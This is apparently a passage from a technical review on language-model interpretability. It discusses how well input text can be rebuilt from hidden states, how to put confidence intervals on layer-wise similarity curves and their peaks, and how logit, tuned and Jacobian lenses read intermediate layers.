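The vectors a model actually computes also have limited capacity because transformers operate on a finite number of bits, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*. A hidden state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 65,536 bits. Specifying one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so one such vector cannot distinguish all possible texts longer than about 3,900 tokens. The theorem about real numbers does not remove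 this limit. Ordinary prose needs fewer bits because it is much more predictable than arbitrary strings, and the limit hardly matters for short texts, since even 16 arbitrary tokens take only about 270 bits.

Zhao and colleagues tried to reconstruct short texts from a single vector. They trained a small network, the adapter, on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to convert the last token's hidden state into a few vectors that a second language model could take in place of token embeddings. The second model, whose weights stayed fixed, then generated a reconstruction of the text. For 16-token passages and layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between the reconstructions and the original texts was 0.48 for single words and 0.28 for pairs of adjacent words. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model rated the reconstructions 0.66 for grammatical structure, 0.74 for entities and 0.91 for topic.

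Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of six layers, from layer 5 to layer 30 of 32, to see how recovery changes with depth. Scores for grammatical structure and the longest shared word sequence peaked at layer 10. Scores for single words and entities peaked at layer 15, and the topic score was high and nearly flat from layer 10 to layer 20. They conclude that structure is most prominent in early to middle layers and meaning in middle to late ones.

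The claim about structure fits their data better than the claim about meaning. BERTScore, their other semantic measure, peaked at layer 10, as structure did, and a plateau between layers 10 and 20 covers relative depths of 0.31 to 0.63, which is not late in the model. The entity ratings were also lenient. One passage listed four actors, and its rebuilt version received full marks for entities even though it kept only one of them and replaced the other three.

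Reconstruction quality fell as passages grew longer. Word overlap dropped from about 0.6 for 8 tokens to about 0.3 for 64, with a clear decline beyond 16, while the topic and entity scores fell much less. Part of the recovered content probably comes from the second model's knowledge of how Wikipedia articles usually read. On invented clinical notes, only about 13% of the rebuilt texts scored above the Wikipedia average, and some began with the address of a medical website. Zhao and colleagues consider this result promising, but the same layer of the same model gives much lower scores when the adapter has not been trained on the type of text.

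### Exact wording and meaning at different depths

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured how much text they could recover from the states at all positions, at several depths of Llama 2 7B, using 479 instructions of up to 63 tokens. Their inverters start from arbitrary input vectors and adjust them until the model's states at the chosen layer match the observed ones. They then replace each vector with the token whose embedding is most similar. One version adjusts the vectors directly. The other, designed for deep layers, builds them from a fixed set of directions, which keeps the search stable. All scores are percentages, and the last column is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and rebuilt text.

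| Layer (of 32) | Search | Exact match | Token F1 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 52.6 | 88.2 | 94.2 |
| 8 | Direct | 6.1 | 87.9 | 95.7 |
| 8 | Fixed directions | 48.2 | 82.6 | 91.0 |
| 16 | Fixed directions | 31.7 | 69.1 | 83.7 |
| 24 | Fixed directions | 27.4 | 75.3 | 88.1 |
| 32 | Fixed directions | 4.0 | 56.0 | 81.3 |

With the direct search, exact match drops sharply between layers 2 and 8 while the cosine score rises slightly. The rebuilt texts at layer 8 contain a few stray tokens, such as "två017" in place of part of a date, and one wrong token is enough to fail exact match. Between layers 16 and 24, exact match falls again while the two looser scores rise. However, an older inverter that recovered no correct tokens still had a cosine score of 44, so the useful part of that scale starts well above zero.

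The exact-match scores depend partly on the search method, so they don't by themselves show that wording fades with depth while meaning stays. The two rows for layer 8 come from the same hidden states, yet exact match is 6% in one and 48% in the other. Dong and colleagues attribute the direct search's failure to gradients of around 10¹², which throw it off course. They suspect the search also contributed to the weak result at layer 16, where it stopped improving after 20,000 steps but continued to 30,000 at layer 24.

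Another comparison in the same paper is stronger evidence for this. On the same texts, an earlier inverter that uses only the model's output scores reached 25.4% exact match and an F1 of 75.2, compared with 4.0% and 56.0 for inversion from the layer 32 states. The model computes its output scores from those states, so the scores cannot contain any information about the text that the states lack, and the better result must come from the better inverter.

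### Why recoverability cannot single out a layer

The same reasoning applies between layers. A model computes each layer's states only from the previous layer's states and its own weights, so the states over all positions can lose information about the text with depth but cannot gain any. When a recovery score rises with depth, as F1 does between layers 16 and 24, the text has become easier for that inverter to rebuild, even though the states contain no more information about it.

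A single position is different because attention keeps bringing in material from other positions. Some of the improvement between layers 5 and 10 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment may reflect a usable amount of content reaching the last token. Even at a single position, though, the state identifies the text in principle, by the theorem.

If every layer keeps the whole input, then anything that follows from the input can be recovered at every layer, so "the meaning is recoverable at layer 15" is true but does not distinguish layer 15 from any other. A table lookup recovers the exact text from the input embeddings, so inversion scores 100% before any layer has run. A reader with access to all positions could then work out the sense of "bank" from "river", but the model has not yet computed it. The theorem also holds for freshly initialized models, which have random weights and have not been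 trained on any language, so perfect recovery does not show that a model has processed meaning.

### Does limited precision change the conclusion?

One can reply that this argument relies on an unrealistic idea of recovery. In the theorem, two states count as different even if they differ only in the twentieth decimal place, a difference that no real system could use, including the model's own later layers. On this view, ease of recovery is what matters, and how it changes across layers does locate something.

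The effect of precision can be tested. Von Strauss shows that the texts in a set stay distinguishable if every hidden state moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two of them, because two states can meet only if at least one of them moves half the distance between them or more. In Llama 3.1 8B, rounding the hidden states to 8 bits produced no collisions in a sample drawn from 100,000 texts. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

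This apparent depth trend in information depends on the kind of disturbance. Von Strauss set the rounding step in proportion to the largest value in each layer, so a few extreme values can make the step very coarse. Noise of a fixed size would instead make states hard to tell apart in the early layers first, because the distances between them are smallest there. Once he divided those distances by the average vector length, they were roughly stable across layers.

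The differences between texts also can't be blurred away without harming the model's predictions. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, reports an inverter that rebuilt 94% of GPT-2 texts exactly from the full sequence of states, and none after he added specially designed noise. But he also tested 1,536 forms of noise on states from single layers, and none of them both kept the model's predictions moderately accurate and made the text moderately hard to pick out from a list of candidates. At the precision models use, short texts can be recovered in practice.

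The part of the reply about limited readers is stronger, because ease of reading is a real and useful property. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method in which one model describes a hidden state in words and a second tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied it to Qwen3-8B. They asked Qwen to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language, either from the text itself or from descriptions of Qwen's hidden states for that text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing of the question, even though the text completely determines the states.

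How much of the text can be rebuilt depends on both the state and the reader. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text. A reader can also work best at a different depth from the one it was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing's basic version learned to describe layer 24 of 36, but in six models trained to keep a secret word, its descriptions revealed the word more reliably when it received a state from an earlier layer.

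So a recovery curve can support a claim about depth if the inverter and the score are specified and the trend persists with other inverters. Like a linear probe result, the claim is then about how easily information can be read from a layer, but an inverter is much more powerful than a linear probe, and its own abilities can hide or create a trend. What the model itself can use depends on how the rest of the model reads the layer, and none of these inverters resembles the rest of the model. An inverter designed to recover the exact words may also be a poor guide to meaning. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a description could meet the training goal of their method by repeating the input verbatim. As training went on, the second model reconstructed the hidden states more accurately, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how Qwen had solved a mathematics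 problem.

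## How are confidence intervals put on a layer curve and on its peak?

Repeating a layer comparison with different sentences will give a somewhat different curve, and its peak may fall at another layer. Confidence intervals show how large this variation is likely to be. A 95% interval is calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. A repetition can involve new texts, new human raters, new prompts or newly trained copies of the model, and an interval covers only the kinds of variation included in its calculation.

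### What an interval covers

Most layer curves come from one trained model and one sample of texts. Resampling the texts gives an interval for other texts of the same kind in that model, but it does not cover a change of prompt. Schiekiera and colleagues found a shift from 30% to 72% depth when they changed the text around each noun, and no interval from resampling the nouns would have included it.

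The interval also doesn't cover a new training run from a different random starting point, or seed. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) computed intervals over seeds. It correlated the probabilities that models assign to words with simple predictors, such as word frequency, at many points in training. Most of the intervals were too narrow to see, so a new training run would probably have given nearly the same correlations on those words. One GPT-2 model had a wide interval late in training because of a single outlying checkpoint, and one outlier can easily widen an interval when there are only a handful of seeds.

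*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) reports clearly what its confidence intervals cover. It computes them from 4,000 resamplings of the evaluation problems and states that they apply to the models as trained and exclude variation between training runs.

### Independent pairs: the Fisher interval

Suppose a layer's cosines have a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with human ratings of 100 sentence pairs, and no sentence occurs in more than one pair. A symmetric interval around 0.70 would be slightly wrong, because a correlation cannot exceed 1 and so has more room to vary downwards. The Fisher transformation stretches the scale to remove most of this asymmetry:

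z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For Pearson's correlation, the standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3). For Spearman's, Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed

SE = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3))

In the example, z = 0.867 and SE = √(1.245/97) = 0.113. The limits on the z scale are 0.867 ± 1.96 × 0.113, or 0.645 and 1.089. The inverse formula, r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), turns them into correlations of 0.57 and 0.80.

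Bonett and Wright checked their formula on simulated data. With a true correlation of 0.7 and 100 items, the intervals contained the true value 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.0% for an older formula. The advantage was larger at 0.9, where the figures were 95.6% and 92.1%. For Kendall's correlation, they give √(0.437/(n − 4)) as the standard error, which is accurate for correlations below 0.8. They warn that heavy-tailed data can seriously distort the Pearson interval, which is another reason to prefer rank correlations for cosines.

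The formula gives wide intervals for small tests. Five pairs with a Spearman correlation of 0.8 give an interval from −0.46 to 0.99, and even that is only a rough guide, because the simulations did not go below 20 items. For an expected correlation of 0.70, an interval with a total width of 0.2 requires 129 items, and a width of 0.1 requires 503.

### Pairs that share words

The most common error is to apply this formula to the pairs in a similarity matrix, which are not independent. Fifty words form 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs, but each word appears in 49 of them. If the layer has an unusual vector for "bank", all 49 cosines involving "bank" will be unusual too.

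An average over all pairs of n items is as precise as an average over somewhere between n/2 and n(n − 1)/2 independent pairs, and the same limits hold approximately for a correlation. For 50 words, the equivalent number of independent pairs is between 25 and 1,225. If the Spearman correlation is 0.40, the confidence interval would run from −0.01 to 0.70 with 25 independent pairs and from 0.35 to 0.45 with 1,225. A researcher who enters 1,225 as the sample size in the formula assumes the most favorable case without checking it.

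The same problem arises with pairs of models. Wu and Khosla plot average similarities between models with bands of one standard error over model pairs. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, but each model appears in 15 of them, so the pairs are not independent and the bands could be nearly four times too narrow. Even if the pairs were independent, one standard error on either side would give only about a 68% confidence interval.

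Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, show that tests that ignore variation between items can often find differences that don't exist. They simulated two models that matched brain activity equally well across 1,000 stimuli, then compared them on a smaller sample of those stimuli. Tests that allowed for variation between human subjects but not between stimuli found a false difference in up to 60% of simulations, when the rate should have been 5%, and adding subjects made the problem worse.

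The remedy is to resample words instead of pairs. This is a form of the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one:

1. Compute the full similarity matrix once for the reference and once for every layer.
2. Draw 50 words at random from the 50, with replacement. On average, about 32 different words come up, some of them more than once.
3. Take the rows and columns of the drawn words from every matrix, repeating those of any word drawn more than once.
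4. Delete every entry that pairs a word with a copy of itself.
5. Correlate each layer's remaining entries with those of the reference, and store the whole curve.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several thousand times. At each layer, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored correlations are the limits of the 95% interval.

Step 4 is easy to forget. Suppose the similarities between different words average 0.3 in both matrices, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A word and its copy have a similarity of 1 in both, which is seven standard deviations above the average. A typical resample contains about 25 such entries, only 2% of the total, but they would raise a Pearson correlation of 0.40 to about 0.70.

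Schütt and colleagues leave these entries out too. In their simulations, the bootstrap estimated the variation between samples accurately with 40 or more items and overestimated it with fewer. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* instead describes basic bootstrap tests as slightly optimistic, so intervals from a few dozen words deserve some caution. If the researcher centers the vectors by subtracting the mean of the same 50 words, that mean also depends on the sample and needs recomputing in every resample. A mean from a separate, larger set of words does not need recomputing.

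When the reference comes from a small group of raters, their judgements are a second source of variation. Resampling raters and words together seems natural, but Schütt and colleagues found that it counts measurement noise three times and makes the interval too wide. Their correction combines the variances from three bootstraps, which resample raters only, words only, and both:

σ² = 2(σ²_raters + σ²_words) − σ²_both

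### Testing for any relation at all

The Mantel test is a permutation test of whether two similarity matrices are related at all. The researcher shuffles the word labels of the reference matrix, moving each word's row and column together, and recomputes the correlation. Shuffling the 1,225 entries separately would again treat them as independent. If b of B shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the observed one,

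p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The test needs enough words to shuffle. Six words have only 720 possible orders, and *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* requires at least 20 items. To test a whole layer curve, the researcher can apply each shuffle to all layers and record only the highest correlation. A layer is significant, after correcting for the number of layers tested, if its observed correlation exceeds 95% of these maxima.

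The Mantel test cannot show that one layer matches the reference better than another. Shuffling simulates the null hypothesis that neither layer is related to the reference, but comparing the layers requires the null hypothesis that both are equally related to it.

It can also fail when the items are not exchangeable. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) examined spatial data, in which measurements from nearby places tend to be alike. When two unrelated variables both had this property, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gave false positives in 25% to 40% of cases where the similarity was strongest. Controlling for geographic distance with a third matrix did not solve the problem. Sentences from the same document may also be alike, since they share names, topic and style. Taking one sentence per document is a simple precaution.

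### Failure rates and rebuilt texts

An order-inversion rate is a proportion, so it needs a different interval. Suppose 18 of 100 independent triplets fail, meaning that the layer places a distractor too close. With p̂ for the observed rate and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which runs from 0.12 to 0.27. The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 0.10 to 0.26. The difference is small here but grows near 0 and 1. If none of 20 triplets fails, the familiar formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero, and so does the bootstrap, because every resample also has no failures. Wilson's formula gives 0 to 0.16. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared such methods for test sets of up to a few hundred questions. Wilson intervals performed well, while the familiar formula and the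 bootstrap did not.

Wilson's formula assumes independent triplets, so it cannot be used directly when triplets share an anchor. Rizwan and colleagues, for example, had 25 CounterFact triplets for each of 5,000 anchors. Here the bootstrap should draw anchors, keep all the triplets of each anchor drawn, and recompute the overall failure rate. With that many anchors, the correction hardly matters. At a failure rate of 40%, the margin would grow from 0.3 percentage points to at most 1.4. With 20 anchors and 500 triplets, it could grow from 4 points to more than 20. If a distractor also occurs with several anchors, the researcher should resample larger groups that share no texts with one another.

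For text inversion, the independent unit is the whole text, because an inverter that gets one token wrong often gets the following ones wrong too. When SIPIT rebuilt all 100 of its test prompts exactly, the Wilson interval for its success rate was 96% to 100%. Treating the 2,000 tokens as independent would raise the lower limit to 99.8%, making the interval far too narrow. For a score such as token F1, the bootstrap resamples whole texts and averages their scores.

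### Comparing two layers

Many readers compare two layers by checking whether their intervals overlap. This is unreliable because both scores come from the same texts. A sample with unusually easy texts raises both scores, so their difference varies less than two separate intervals suggest. For scores A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Two layers might have correlations of 0.70 and 0.64, each with a standard error of 0.05. Their intervals, roughly 0.60 to 0.80 and 0.54 to 0.74, overlap heavily. But if the sampling errors of the two layers correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.022, and the interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.10, which excludes zero.

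The inversion results of Dong and colleagues show why published scores are often not enough for a comparison. They rebuilt 31.7% of 479 instructions exactly from layer 16 of Llama 2 and 27.4% from layer 24, which is about 152 texts against 131. The Wilson intervals, 28% to 36% and 24% to 32%, overlap. Whether the difference is larger than chance depends on which texts succeeded:

| | Rebuilt only from layer 16 | Rebuilt only from layer 24 | Difference, with 95% interval |
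|---|---|---|---|
| Same texts mostly succeed at both layers | 21 | 0 | 4.4 points (2.6 to 6.2) |
| Different texts succeed | 80 | 59 | 4.4 points (−0.4 to 9.2) |

Both rows are hypothetical, and both fit the published percentages. Only the results for individual texts could show which is closer to the truth.

For correlations, the bootstrap accounts for the pairing between layers as long as every layer uses the same words in each resample. The researcher subtracts one layer's correlation from the other's in each resample and takes percentiles of the differences. An interval that includes zero does not prove that the layers are equal. To support that claim, the researcher has to choose a negligible difference in advance, say 0.02, and show that the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02.

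Schütt and colleagues tested layer comparisons by simulating brain recordings from one layer of AlexNet, an image network, and then trying to identify that layer from the recordings. When they resampled both subjects and stimuli and applied their correction, a wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 0.3% of simulations. They note that errors would be more frequent among more similar candidates. Neighbouring transformer layers are probably similar in this way, since each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives.

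### Bands for the whole curve

Separate 95% intervals at each layer contain the whole true curve less than 95% of the time. With 32 layers and independent errors, at least one interval would miss its true value 81% of the time. Errors at neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the actual figure is lower, but still above 5%.

The stored bootstrap curves provide a band that covers all layers together. Let ρ_ℓ be the observed correlation at layer ℓ, ρ_ℓ* its value in one resample, and s_ℓ the standard deviation of those values over all resamples. For each resample, compute the largest standardized deviation anywhere on the curve:

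M = max over ℓ of |ρ_ℓ* − ρ_ℓ| / s_ℓ

The band is ρ_ℓ ± c · s_ℓ, where c is the 95th percentile of M. For 32 layers, c normally falls between 1.96, the value for a single layer, and about 3.16, the value from a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Correlations near 1 need the Fisher transformation first.

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, compared each layer's hidden states for colours, musical pitches, emotions and tastes with human similarity judgements. An interval around one layer's score would show how precisely the study measured that layer's match with the human data. But the paper's main conclusion is that the match rises, peaks and then weakens across layers. The weakening could be tested with an interval for the difference between the peak and a later layer,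 computed from the same resampled stimuli. This interval would be most useful for taste, where the curves were noisiest.

### An interval for the peak layer

The bootstrap curves also show how uncertain the peak's position is. The researcher records which layer scores highest in each resample and reports how often each layer does so. Suppose the peak falls within layers 13 to 16 in 1,500 of 2,000 resamples and at layer 24 or 25 in the other 500. A 95% percentile interval might run from 13 to 25, although the peak never fell within layers 17 to 23. The frequencies are more informative because they show two separate groups of layers where the peak may lie.

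When a curve is flat, tiny changes in score can move the peak by many layers, and the bootstrap is less reliable. A better summary is the set of layers whose scores are statistically indistinguishable from the best layer's. To find this set, the researcher computes the difference between each layer's score and the best layer's, puts a curve-wide band on those differences, and keeps the layers whose band includes zero. Tikhomirova and Wulff found broad peaks, which suggests that this set will often cover a large part of the network.

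No method can locate a peak outside the layers that a study tested. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that correctness is easiest to detect at about 65% to 70% depth in five models. They tested seven depths, from 60% to 90%. In Llama-3.2-1B the best was 60%, the shallowest tested, so a better layer could lie closer to the input.

### Choosing a layer on separate data

The score at the selected peak is usually too high, because the layer with the highest score tends to be one with a positive sampling error. If all 32 layers had a true correlation of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.05, with independent errors, the highest score would average about 0.70. If the errors were correlated at 0.9, it would still average about 0.63. An ordinary bootstrap interval at the selected layer does not remove this bias.

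Choosing the layer on one set of texts and scoring it on another gives a fair estimate of how well that layer performs, even if a small selection set led to a poor choice. Armstrong and colleagues chose the layer on 20% of their questions and measured accuracy on the other 80%. A similarity matrix has to be split by word. Splitting 50 words in half leaves 300 pairs in each half, and the 625 pairs that join the halves go unused. Swapping the roles of the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the lost precision, but the two scores may be for different layers.

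### Seven significant layers, one set of questions

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, applied several of these methods to Llama-3.1-70B working as an agent that searches for evidence to answer questions. They ran each question ten times and compared the last token's hidden states across runs at the fourth step. Questions with more similar states also had less variation in the number of steps per run. (They call this similarity "representational commitment", but it does not measure whether later layers still change an interpretation.)

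They averaged the cosines between runs before correlating, so that each of the 94 questions contributed one value and could count as a separate item. At layer 40 of 80, the correlation was −0.35, with a Fisher interval of −0.51 to −0.16. A permutation test with 10,000 shuffles was significant at all seven reported layers, from 32 to 80, with p between 0.0003 and 0.0019.

Those seven results come from the same questions and have nearly equal correlations, between −0.31 and −0.35, so they are not independent confirmations. Mehta and Datta scanned 55 combinations of step and layer, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/55, or about 0.0009. They report that layer 40 passes. Layer 32 also passes, but the other five do not. The evidence for the peak's location is weaker still. Layer 8 had a larger correlation, −0.40, and the strongest layer was 64 in an 80-layer Qwen model and 16 in Phi-3. Mehta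 and Datta rightly call the peak locations exploratory.

They also used partial correlations, which measure how two quantities are related after removing what each shares with a third. With k control variables, the Fisher standard error becomes 1/√(n − k − 3). Controlling for accuracy and question difficulty strengthened the correlation to −0.45, with an interval of −0.60 to −0.26. Controlling for overlap in the text that the runs had retrieved changed it to 0.09, with an interval of about −0.12 to 0.29 by the same formula. Much of the original association therefore came from runs that had retrieved similar text. The first interval was computed correctly, but confidence intervals don't account for variables left out of the analysis.

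### Intervals over words instead of contexts

*From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) maps a hidden state in GPT-2 Small back to the input and measures how strongly each token position contributes. At layer 6 of 12, positions holding a relevant cue exceeded random positions by 0.190, with a 95% resampling interval of 0.096 to 0.297.

That interval comes from resampling words, keeping each word's examples together. Resampling individual contexts would have treated ten sentences about one word as ten independent pieces of evidence, probably making the interval too narrow. For a second experiment, on grammatical agreement, Shu resampled sentence templates, since sentences from one template differ in only a few words. However, resampling words alone misses part of the variation if several words share the same contexts.

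Shu describes layer 6 as an exploratory peak and the interval as conditional on the selected layer. The interval is therefore evidence of an effect at layer 6 for words like those tested. It does not account for the search that selected layer 6, or show that the effect is larger there than at layer 5 or 7.

### Reporting checklist

- Name the unit of resampling (words, texts, anchors, raters, models or seeds), give the number of units, and list the kinds of variation that the interval leaves out.
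- Describe the prompt, pooling method, correlation measure and any centering, including whether each resample repeats the centering.
- Give the interval method and the number of resamples. For similarity matrices, explain how the analysis treats duplicated items.
- Label bands as pointwise or curve-wide, and as 95% intervals or standard errors.
- Support any claim that one layer beats another with a paired interval for the difference. Support a claim of equality with a margin fixed beforehand.
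- Report how often each layer was the peak across resamples, which layers the study tested, and whether the peak fell at the edge of that range.
- State which data determined the choice of layer. If the same data produced the score, call the result exploratory.
- Count every combination of layer, prompt and measure examined, including those that gave no result, and correct for that number.
- Test simpler explanations, such as shared words or text length, with their own intervals.
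- Publish the scores of individual items at every layer, or the full similarity matrices, so that others can make paired comparisons.

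## What does each layer say when it is read through the vocabulary?

A lens converts an intermediate hidden state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, as the unembedding does after the last layer, and so produces a ranked list of words. Unlike a layer curve, a lens doesn't need anything outside the model, such as human ratings or labelled examples, to score hidden states against. Researchers can use it to see how a prediction forms across layers, and they sometimes find words for things the model is not about to write.

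Training fits the unembedding only to the last layer's output, so every lens has to account for the difference between that output and layer ℓ's. The reading depends on how the lens does this.

### Three ways to reach the unembedding

The last hidden state is the state at layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add:

h_L = h_ℓ + Σ_(k>ℓ) (a_k + m_k)

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, replaces the sum with zero:

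logit lens: W_U norm(h_ℓ)

The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at layer 5 as at the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 and poorly for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

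They also measured the lens's bias. They averaged its probabilities over many texts, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages p (final) and q (lens):

D(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log₂(p(v)/q(v))

For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives a token drawn from the final distribution a sixteenth of its proper probability. On the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. If a lens underestimates the probabilities of the same tokens across many layers, a later rise in those probabilities may only mean that the lens's error is shrinking.

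Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens: W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix A_ℓ adjusts for directions whose role changes with depth. Training keeps the model fixed and chooses A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output. The resulting lens has much less bias and predicts the final output better. It assumes that one map per layer is good enough for all texts. It also assumes, more questionably, that the content of a hidden state is the output it will lead to.

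Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one number in a final hidden state changes when one number in h_ℓ changes slightly. The lens uses an average of these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)

Jacobian lens: W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

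The average runs over 1,000 prompts, positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. A token therefore scores highly if the hidden state tends to make the model more likely to write it, now or later. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The Jacobian lens assumes that the effects of tiny changes scale linearly and that the average context represents the current one fairly well. In its basic form, it can show only concepts that have their own token.

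A simplified case shows how the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens can give different readings of the same layer. Suppose the hidden state at layer ℓ contains "France" with strength x, which is 0 in some texts and 1 in others. Later layers keep "France" and add "Paris" with strength 3 whenever x exceeds 0.5. A tuned lens learns that x = 1 leads to a final state with 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "France", so it ranks "Paris" first at layer ℓ, before any layer has computed it. The Jacobian lens uses only the effect of a tiny change in x. When x is near 0 or 1, such a change affects "France" but not "Paris", so the lens shows "France". Real layers respond more smoothly, but the Anthropic researchers found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output when a problem has unspoken intermediate steps.

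Belrose and colleagues showed that the directions their tuned lens relies on also tend to have a large influence on the model's output. This is good evidence that the lens does not depend on irrelevant correlations, but it doesn't settle the present point, because the "France" direction could influence the output by leading to "Paris".

### Early guesses and how few of them last

Read through the tuned lens, the first layer of Pythia-6.9B mostly ranks very common tokens highest. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also measured how often the model's final prediction differs from the first layer's top token. It differed about 80% of the time when that token was one of the ten most frequent in the language, and almost always when it was outside the top hundred. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

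The study describes the model as guessing from corpus statistics and then refining the guess. However, a lens trained to match the final output will fall back on overall token frequencies whenever the hidden state gives it little information, because that minimizes its average error. The frequent tokens may therefore come from the lens rather than from a guess by the model.

The researchers checked for this kind of bias in two ways. They found that the lens's average probability for frequent tokens was comparable to the model's at every layer, and that frequent tokens still dominated after they trained a lens with updates for the most common token cut by a factor of 1,000. These checks make a crude bias unlikely, but frequent tokens could still rank first because the lens has little other information to use. If a lens gave "the" a probability of 6% at every position, and every other token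 less, its average for "the" could be exactly right and "the" would still rank first every time. The safest conclusion is that early layers hold little information about the next token that a linear map can extract, and the researchers interpret the checks the same way.

The layer at which the predicted token becomes the top guess depends on what the model has to predict. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. For facts whose answer takes three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top around layer 27 in Pythia, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12, because each token already written leaves less to work out.

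On multiple-choice questions, the letters A, B, C and D rose to the top of the ranking within about the first half of Pythia's layers, but the leading letter kept changing in later layers. On a sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer, whatever the right answer was. A model can thus narrow its output to the four letters early and select one of them much later.

### Three bands of depth

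The Jacobian lens gives different readings in the middle layers because it also picks up words that the model may write later or not at all. In one test, the Anthropic researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence that contained the word "crookedly". They read the hidden states partway through "crookedly". The output contained nothing about arithmetic, but with increasing depth the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and in the final layers to the rest of "crookedly".

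To find where such readings occur in general, they numbered the model's depth from 0 to 100 and sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so no boundary is more precise than about four points. They found three bands, which they call sensory, workspace and motor, and four statistics that change at roughly the same depths:

| Statistic | Before about 38 | About 38 to 92 | After about 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top readings include the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
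| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top reading persists at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls back towards chance |
| Share of dimensions that the lens's token vectors span | Small | Large | Somewhat larger |

Excess kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest:

E[(x − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3

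The excess kurtosis of the lens's scores across the vocabulary is zero if the scores follow a bell curve. It would be about 7.7 if 10 of 10,000 tokens scored ten standard deviations above an otherwise bell-shaped distribution. A value near zero suggests that the lens is returning noise, and a high value suggests that it is picking out a few words. Persistence distinguishes a topic, which stays the same over many positions, from a prediction, which changes with every token. These two measures together are the main reason for describing the middle band as holding abstract concepts.

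The fourth statistic measures how many dimensions the lens's token vectors, the rows of W_U J_ℓ, spread over. It doesn't use hidden states. Before about 38, the rows are concentrated in a small subspace, so the lens could hardly distinguish most tokens whatever the hidden states contained. The lack of readable content in the early layers might therefore be due to a limitation of the lens.

The researchers warn that either the Jacobian lens misses content in the early layers, or these layers contain nothing that is linearly accessible and ready to affect the model's words. Averaging could easily make the lens miss content. If a direction made "bank" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect would be zero, even though it had an effect in every context. A change also appeared near 38 in an experiment with blended word embeddings,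 which does not depend on the lens, so the boundary is probably real.

Meaning appears before the boundary, whatever the boundary marks. Bogdan's probes decode simple facts about objects best from the early layers of a Llama model, at depths where the Jacobian lens shows nothing in Sonnet 4.5. The models differ, but there is no obvious reason such facts would appear so much later in Sonnet.

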